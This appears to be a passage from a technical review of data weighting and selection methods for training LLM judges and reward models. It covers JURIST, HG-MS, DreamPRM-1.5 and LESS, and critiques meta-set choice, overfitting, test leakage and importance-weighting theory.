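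The paper that introduced HG-MS compared equal weights with three bi-level methods: the earlier ScaleBiO and two versions of HG-MS. A model can often fit the training data about equally well in many ways, some of which do better on the validation data than others. One version of HG-MS therefore tries several short training branches and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss before updating the weights. The other version uses only one branch, so it skips this choice.

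| Method | Weight on clean data (ideal 1) | Test loss | Weight on Chinese (nominal 0.6) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 2.610 | 0.500 | 2.407 |
| ScaleBiO | 0.922 | 2.443 | 0.623 | 2.371 |
| One branch | 0.930 | 2.454 | 0.540 | 2.307 |
| HG-MS | 0.962 | 2.437 | 0.514 | 2.298 |

All three methods gave the corrupted source less than 8% of the weight, which cut the test loss by about 0.16. This is good evidence that a validation set can expose bad data.

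The language task is less reassuring. HG-MS ended with nearly equal weights but had a much lower test loss than training with equal weights, and the small change in the final weights can hardly explain that gain. The weights earlier in training may have mattered, or the methods may differ in how well they train the model. HG-MS also uses the validation set to pick the model directly when it chooses among branches. ScaleBiO came closest to the nominal mixture but gained the least of the three methods. That mixture isn't necessarily the best one to train on, since the model may need more training on one language than the other. A lower test loss therefore doesn't prove that a method has found better weights.

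Masiha and colleagues removed part of this ambiguity in a larger experiment with ten sources of mathematics data. They converted the learned weights into a number of examples from each source, then fine-tuned a fresh model on that mixture. On GSM8K, Qwen-2-7B, a 2024 model, scored 60.0% with equal weights, 75.7% with ScaleBiO's weights and 82.0% with HG-MS's weights. The corresponding scores for Gemma-2-9B, also from 2024, were 78.1%, 79.6% and 80.9%. These figures come from one random seed, but Qwen-2-7B's 22-point gain over equal weights is too large to be due to chance in the choice of the 1,319 test questions. The value of weighting evidently varies widely between models, even with the same data.

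### Selecting samples once, before training

Selection can be seen as weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1, although the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists the two as separate categories. Gradient-based selection is the most similar to JURIST's method. LESS (2024), for example, compares the gradient of each training sample with gradients from a small set of target examples and trains only on the samples that match best.

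Chen, Yang and Wu (2026), in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, derive this kind of score from the bi-level problem. They replace the full training run with a single gradient step from a fixed checkpoint, which gives each sample the score

$$s_i = \eta\,\langle g_i, g_{\text{val}} \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_i$ the sample's gradient and $g_{\text{val}}$ the validation gradient. This is the same inner product that drives a weight in JURIST. The difference is that JURIST recalculates it throughout training, while one-shot selection calculates it once and then keeps the top-ranked samples.

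A score computed at one point in training can go out of date. A sample that teaches the judge a lot at the start may be useless once the judge has learned from it, but it stays in the selected set. The scores also don't account for near-copies, so a hundred versions of one useful problem all get the same high score. Chen, Yang and Wu partly correct for this with a second term that lowers a sample's score if it pushes the model in a direction where the pool as a whole already pushes strongly.

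In the experiment with ten mathematics sources, neither approach was consistently better. On GSM8K, LESS scored 74.5% with Llama-3-8B, ahead of ScaleBiO's 66.2%, but only 65.3% with Qwen-2-7B, behind ScaleBiO's 75.7%. HG-MS had the best score in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks, but its lead over LESS with Llama-3-8B on GSM8K was only about five questions. LESS ran out of memory on a 32-billion-parameter model.

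Importance resampling needs no gradients. It estimates how much more common each kind of sample is in the target data than in the pool, often from simple features such as word counts, and draws training samples in proportion to that ratio. JURIST's domain filter is a crude version whose only feature is the domain. A finer version could also use the candidates' style and the problem's difficulty. But it would not account for what the judge has already learned, so it would keep drawing problems of the right kind even after the judge could handle them well.

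A random sample is the simplest alternative to any selection method, and it performs surprisingly well. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), one of two papers that year to reach this conclusion, tested a range of methods on large collections of instruction data.

One study trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 10,000 selected samples and compared each selection method with five random draws of the same size. No method consistently beat the random average by more than one point, and most scores fell within the range of the five random runs. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the methods are useless, but the results do rule out large, reliable gains in that setting.

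The other paper, *Chasing Random* (2024), found that a method's ranking changes with the dataset, the number of samples and the benchmark, and that some methods perform worse than random selection. Selecting the data also often took more resources than fine-tuning on all of it, which removes the main practical reason for selecting it.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) also found that many methods did worse than random selection, this time with pools of millions of samples. One exception was RDS, which picks the samples whose internal representations in a language model are most similar to those of the target examples. It beat random selection even when both had the same total computing budget, including the compute used for selection.

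All three papers study how to select part of a broad pool of instruction data, often for general-purpose assistants without a single target task. JURIST has a specific target and keeps the whole pool, so a good weighting is more likely to help and a bad one is less likely to do harm. The corresponding baseline for JURIST, the whole pool with equal weights, was the strongest of the five simpler options.

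## How close the meta set must be, and how it can fail

A meta set like JURIST's is supposed to help because it resembles the test. To see how much the resemblance matters, Qin and colleagues replaced the meta set with problems and candidates from BigCodeBench, but still drew the training pool and the test from LiveCodeBench. BigCodeBench's library tasks are a poor match for contest problems, yet the average over four policy models fell only from 58.0% to 57.4%, and the average on hard problems stayed at 38.9%.

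Across 524 selections (four policy models on 131 problems each), the judge with the mismatched meta set found three fewer passing programs. On the 244 selections for hard problems, it found the same number.

This is evidence against a strong version of the claim, but Qin and colleagues don't report an important comparison, the four-policy average of an unweighted judge. If that judge also scored 57.4%, the swap would have erased the gain from weighting. The result on hard problems makes this less likely, because nearly all of the gain in the main experiment came from them. But each figure comes from one evaluation run of one trained judge, and a difference of three selections could be due to chance.

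The best evidence for the claim is that training and meta samples aligned slightly better when their programs came from the same policy model. The difference of 0.025 is clearly above zero, but its practical importance is hard to judge. Each gradient came from only eight judgments, and the resulting noise lowers measured similarity. The difference was also largest for DeepSeek's programs, which the real training pool lacks, so it could not have affected the learned weights there.

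The difficulty of the meta problems seems to matter even less. Hard training samples aligned 1.20 to 1.29 times as well as easy ones, regardless of how difficult the meta problems were. The judge had trained with the full meta set in each case, so this shows how the next update would change, not what a whole run with an easy meta set would produce.

### Why a mismatched meta set might still work

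The candidates may matter more than the problems. On both benchmarks, o4-mini and DeepSeek supply the meta data, so the BigCodeBench meta set presumably contained their programs too. The swap would then have changed the task but kept the candidates similar.

Perhaps any collection of correctly labeled code comparisons would work as a meta set, because much of what the meta set measures may be general skill at judging code. Every training sample aligned with the meta set as a whole, and in a run with only hard meta problems, alignment grew about tenfold for training samples of every difficulty.

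The meta set also adjusts itself to some extent. Its loss has the same form as the training loss, so its gradient is

$$g_{\text{meta}} = -\sum_{j \in \text{meta}} \psi_j \nabla m_j,$$

where $\psi_j$ is the learning signal on meta sample $j$ and $m_j$ its margin. A meta sample that the judge has mastered contributes almost nothing. Easy problems therefore count for less than their share of the meta set suggests, and two meta sets with different mixes can pull in similar directions.

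Finally, the six domain weights may move too little for the choice of meta set to matter. JURIST updates their scores with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0001, so each update changes a score by at most about 0.0001. If updates come every eight iterations, as the settings suggest, a run of 20,000 iterations has 2,500 updates, and no score can move by more than about 0.25. One domain's weight could then be at most about 1.65 times another's, but matching the test's share of hard problems would require a ratio of nearly 3 (2.03 to 0.69).

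An experiment could separate most of these explanations by varying the problems and the candidates independently, with equally many pairs in every meta set:

| Meta set | Gain if problems matter | Gain if candidates matter | Gain if any valid meta set works |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, strong policy models | Full | Full | Full |
| New problems, weak policy models | Full | Small | Full |
| Old problems, strong policy models | Small | Full | Full |
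| Old problems, weak policy models | Small | Small | Full |
| New problems, strong policy models, labels shuffled | None | None | None |

The last row is a control, with weights learned from random labels. If it improved accuracy as much as the other rows, the meta set would not be the cause of the gain. Five training runs per row would take about 17 days on two A100 GPUs. The final weights are worth comparing as well as the accuracies, because the weights don't depend on which 131 problems are in the test. If the weights barely differ between rows, the first thing to change is their learning rate.

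DreamPRM-1.5 also suggests that a meta set that only loosely matches the test can be enough. Cao and Xie used their MMMU-Pro meta set and tested on R-Bench-V, a visual reasoning benchmark with a different mix of problems. A single answer from GPT-5-mini scored 27.9%. Choosing among four answers raised this to 31.3% with the small weighting network and 30.8% with the table of weights. But they don't report results for an unweighted reward model on R-Bench-V, so the gain may come from using a reward model at all rather than from the weighting.

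### Overfitting to the meta set

A meta set can also fit the test well and still mislead, because the weights can adapt to its individual samples. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of training sample $i$ and $h_j$ the gradient of meta sample $j$. One training step with learning rate $\beta$ changes the loss on meta sample $j$ by about

$$-\beta \sum_i \alpha_i \langle g_i, h_j \rangle.$$

There is one such equation for each meta sample and one unknown, $\alpha_i$, for each weight. If there are more weights than meta samples and the gradients are sufficiently varied, the weights can be chosen to produce any set of changes in the meta samples' losses. They can therefore lower the loss on every meta sample at once, even one with a wrong label. Training samples that happen to push the model toward that wrong label then get more weight.

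DreamPRM-1.5 has about 10,000 weights in its table and about 1,200 meta samples. Limiting each weight to between 0 and 2 rules out many solutions but leaves a lot of freedom. JURIST's six domain weights must add up to 1, so only five can vary freely, far too few to fit over a hundred problems individually.

This may be why domain weights did best for the JURIST judge trained with GRPO. Over five evaluation runs, it averaged 71.5% on hard problems with domain weights, 69.8% with the small network and 69.5% with a weight per sample. But these differences amount to only about one problem out of 61. Each weight in the per-sample table also gets few updates.

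A developer can easily check for overfitting by learning the weights on most of the meta problems and tracking the loss on the rest. If the loss keeps falling on the problems used for learning but rises on the held-out ones, the weights have begun to fit individual samples. This check leaves even fewer meta problems for learning the weights.

Tuning settings against the meta score causes a slower version of the same problem. The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limits this by hiding the held-out score most of the time. When the analyst asks for a score, the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and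 it can do this only a fixed number of times.

That works for choosing between a few settings. Learning weights is much harder, because every update uses a gradient with millions of components. Protecting each one with noise would probably hide the signal from a hundred or so problems. A separate validation set for the settings is more practical.

### Using the test set as the meta set

As a "sanity check", Cao and Xie used the test questions as the meta set in their tuning experiments on halves of the MMMU validation set. The reward model still trained only on the training pool, but the weights now depended on the test answers. The table compares the results with those of the ordinary runs.

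| Type of weights | Training samples | Number of weights or parameters | Other half as meta set | Test half as meta set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain weights | 100,000 | 20 | 80.9% | 84.8% | 3.9 |
| Table | 1,000 | 1,000 | 82.4% | 88.7% | 6.3 |
| Table | 10,000 | 10,000 | 83.8% | 88.7% | 4.9 |
| Table | 100,000 | 100,000 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 1.3 |
| Network | 1,000 | 41 | 80.9% | 89.1% | 8.2 |
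| Network | 10,000 | 41 | 82.0% | 87.1% | 5.1 |
| Network | 100,000 | 41 | 83.6% | 85.0% | 1.4 |
| Network | 100,000 | 121 | 83.5% | 86.8% | 3.3 |
| Network | 100,000 | 201 | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 |

The check measures how far the weights can steer the reward model toward a particular set of questions, which helps show whether a weighting method has enough freedom. If the method can't improve the score even with access to the answers, a better meta set won't help.

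The score isn't fair, because the test answers influence the weights and the weights influence the reward model. Cao and Xie correctly write that there is no direct leakage into the reward model, but the indirect leakage raises the score by up to eight points here.

They also conclude that the remaining gap in performance comes mainly from distribution shift between the meta set and the test set. The results in the table suggest instead that the weights fitted the particular questions in the meta set. The two sets are halves of one benchmark, so they should have nearly the same distribution if the split was random, yet the gap for the table with 10,000 weights is 4.9 points, or about 22 of the 450 questions.

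The last three rows show the usual pattern of overfitting. As the network grew from 41 to 201 parameters, its score rose by 2.5 points when it was trained on the test answers and fell by 0.5 when it wasn't. The fall is only about two questions, but there is no sign that the extra capacity helped on new ones.

Some of the gaps are hard to explain through the weights. The network trained on 1,000 samples has the largest gap, although its weights hardly changed during training. If the weights stay almost constant, the choice of questions used to adjust them should make little difference. Cao and Xie may have chosen the best point in training by its score on the meta set, which would favour the check even with fixed weights, but they don't say how they chose it.

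### Shared questions and shared policy models

A meta set that accidentally contains test questions causes a milder version of the same leak. DreamPRM-1.5 is an obvious case to check, because its meta set comes from MMMU-Pro and its main test is the MMMU validation set.

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a newer benchmark from MMMU. They removed questions that language models could answer without the image, drew 1,800 from the rest, expanded the answer options from four to as many as ten, and dropped 70 more questions on review. The core content of the remaining 1,730 did not change. According to the question identifiers in the published data, some come from the MMMU validation set and others from its test set. The full MMMU-Pro therefore shares questions with the benchmark on which DreamPRM-1.5 was scored.

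If Cao and Xie left out the validation part as they describe, none of the shared questions remained in the final meta set. However, they describe applying their text filters for near-copies only to the training pool, so the meta set might still contain a question very similar to a test question, though nothing in either paper shows that it does. Their tuning on halves of the validation set is the clearer leak.

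JURIST's split by date keeps its meta problems and test problems apart. What they share is a policy model, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which wrote candidates for both. This reveals no test answers, but it lets the weights adapt to the habits of the model in the main test. Results with the other policy models help only a little:

| Policy model | Where the judge's training used it | Random choice | JURIST | Gain in points |
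|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | Meta set | 76.0% | 84.7% | 8.7 |
| o4-mini (high) | Meta set | 75.8% | 81.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Training pool | 23.3% | 26.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Training pool | 36.9% | 38.9% | 2.0 |

The judge beats random choice with all four policy models, so it works on more than DeepSeek's programs. The gains are larger for the two models in the meta set, but the meta set may not be the reason, since the possible gain also differs between policy models.

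Since none of the four is new to the training process, a better test would be to leave DeepSeek out of the meta set, retrain the judge, and test it on DeepSeek's programs. That takes one 16-hour run. Testing the existing judge on a fifth policy model would take even less time, since evaluating it on DeepSeek's candidates takes seven minutes.

### Whether weights affect the final model

Even a perfect meta set doesn't help if the weights don't change what the model finally learns. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that they often don't. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the classifier predicted "dog". After up to 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most weights. The effect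 also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The reason is that a flexible model can classify every training example correctly, so it never has to trade one example against another. For an example with a large margin $m$, the usual classification loss is close to $e^{-m}$. A weight $\alpha$ turns this into

$$\alpha e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log \alpha)},$$

which is the same as reducing the margin by $\log \alpha$. For a weight of 256 that is only about 5.5. As training continues, the margins grow without limit and a fixed reduction matters less and less. GRPO offers no escape from this, since its learning signal also shrinks exponentially with the margin.

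Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the objection to weights that change during training, as JURIST's do. (ERM is ordinary training with equal weights.) Their proof is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training samples and a squared-error loss. Suppose the model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training samples. One has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the other has input (0, 1, 0) and target 2. Each training step can only add multiples of these two inputs, so the third parameter stays at zero, and the only parameters that fit both samples are (1, 2, 0). A larger weight on the first sample makes the first parameter reach 1 sooner, but training still ends at (1, 2, 0).

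Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. It holds when the weights settle at values above zero, the learning rate is small, and training continues until the training error reaches zero. Regularisation, meaning a penalty on large parameters, can change the conclusion only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that one common penalty restored part of the effect, while dropout, another common method, did not.

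The most convincing reply for JURIST is that its training stops long before this point. In the run with only hard meta problems, the average learning signal on the pool was between 0.22 and 0.33 at every measurement, out of a maximum of 0.5. It would be close to zero if the judge had fully learned the pool. Theory supports the idea that weights matter this early in training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the effect for networks with more parameters than data, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also treats training with a limited number of steps as a separate case.

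Another reply, from *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), is that the earlier failures all involved losses with the exponential shape described above. A loss that shrinks more slowly might preserve the effect of the weights. But the later proof by Zhai and colleagues uses squared error, so changing the loss doesn't always help.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the best bi-level solution puts all the weight on useful samples, even though they assume that the model can fit every training sample. This is compatible with Zhai and colleagues' result because the two settings differ. In Xiao and colleagues' theorem, a sample can end up with no weight, so the model needn't fit it. The meta loss also determines which model is selected from all those that fit the weighted data equally well. In Zhai and colleagues' setting, every sample keeps some weight, and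 gradient descent alone determines which model results. JURIST's softmax weights are always above zero, so a long enough run would be closer to Zhai and colleagues' setting.

A developer can check whether the weights' effect fades by comparing a weighted and an unweighted judge at several points during training. If their accuracies on held-out problems first separate and then converge, the run is too long for the weights to help. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) also covers weights that the model learns along with its other parameters, so the check is still needed when the weights are learned.

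### When to replace the meta set

A meta set taken from recent problems ages with them. Neither JURIST nor DreamPRM-1.5 tests how quickly this happens, but several signs would justify a replacement:

- A classifier can easily tell the meta set from recent problems and candidates.
- The judge's accuracy on newly labeled comparisons is well below its accuracy on the meta set. With 100 new problems and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is four points, so this reveals a drop of ten points but not one of three.
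- The judge gets most meta comparisons right every time, so few of them still affect the weights.
- The developer switches to a new policy model.

Even if only the policy model has changed, using new problems is safer than generating new candidates for the old ones. Unit tests would label the new candidates automatically, but the new model may have seen the old problems during its own training. Its programs for them could then be more polished than its programs for unfamiliar problems and fail less often.

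In the simplest schedule, the old meta set joins the training pool, the old test set becomes the meta set, and the newest problems become the test set. For JURIST, the pool would run to January 2025, the meta set would cover February to April 2025, and the test set would begin in May. The old test set has too few problems with both passing and failing candidates to serve as the meta set by itself, so the developer would have to add problems from earlier months or draw more candidates per problem.

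Once the old test set influences the weights, it can no longer give a fair score. The new test set must stay out of the training pool, the meta set and the choice of settings. Its problems must be checked again for near-copies in the training pool and the meta set, and the test should include at least one policy model whose outputs appear in neither. Holding back a second group of new problems for choosing settings also helps, because the test set is then needed only once.

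The old judge should also be scored on the new test, because comparing both judges on the same problems shows whether the refresh was worthwhile. Comparing scores from different periods would mix the judge's improvement with changes in the problems. Retraining JURIST costs about $64 at the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that Qin and colleagues use, so collecting the problems and generating candidates will probably cost more.
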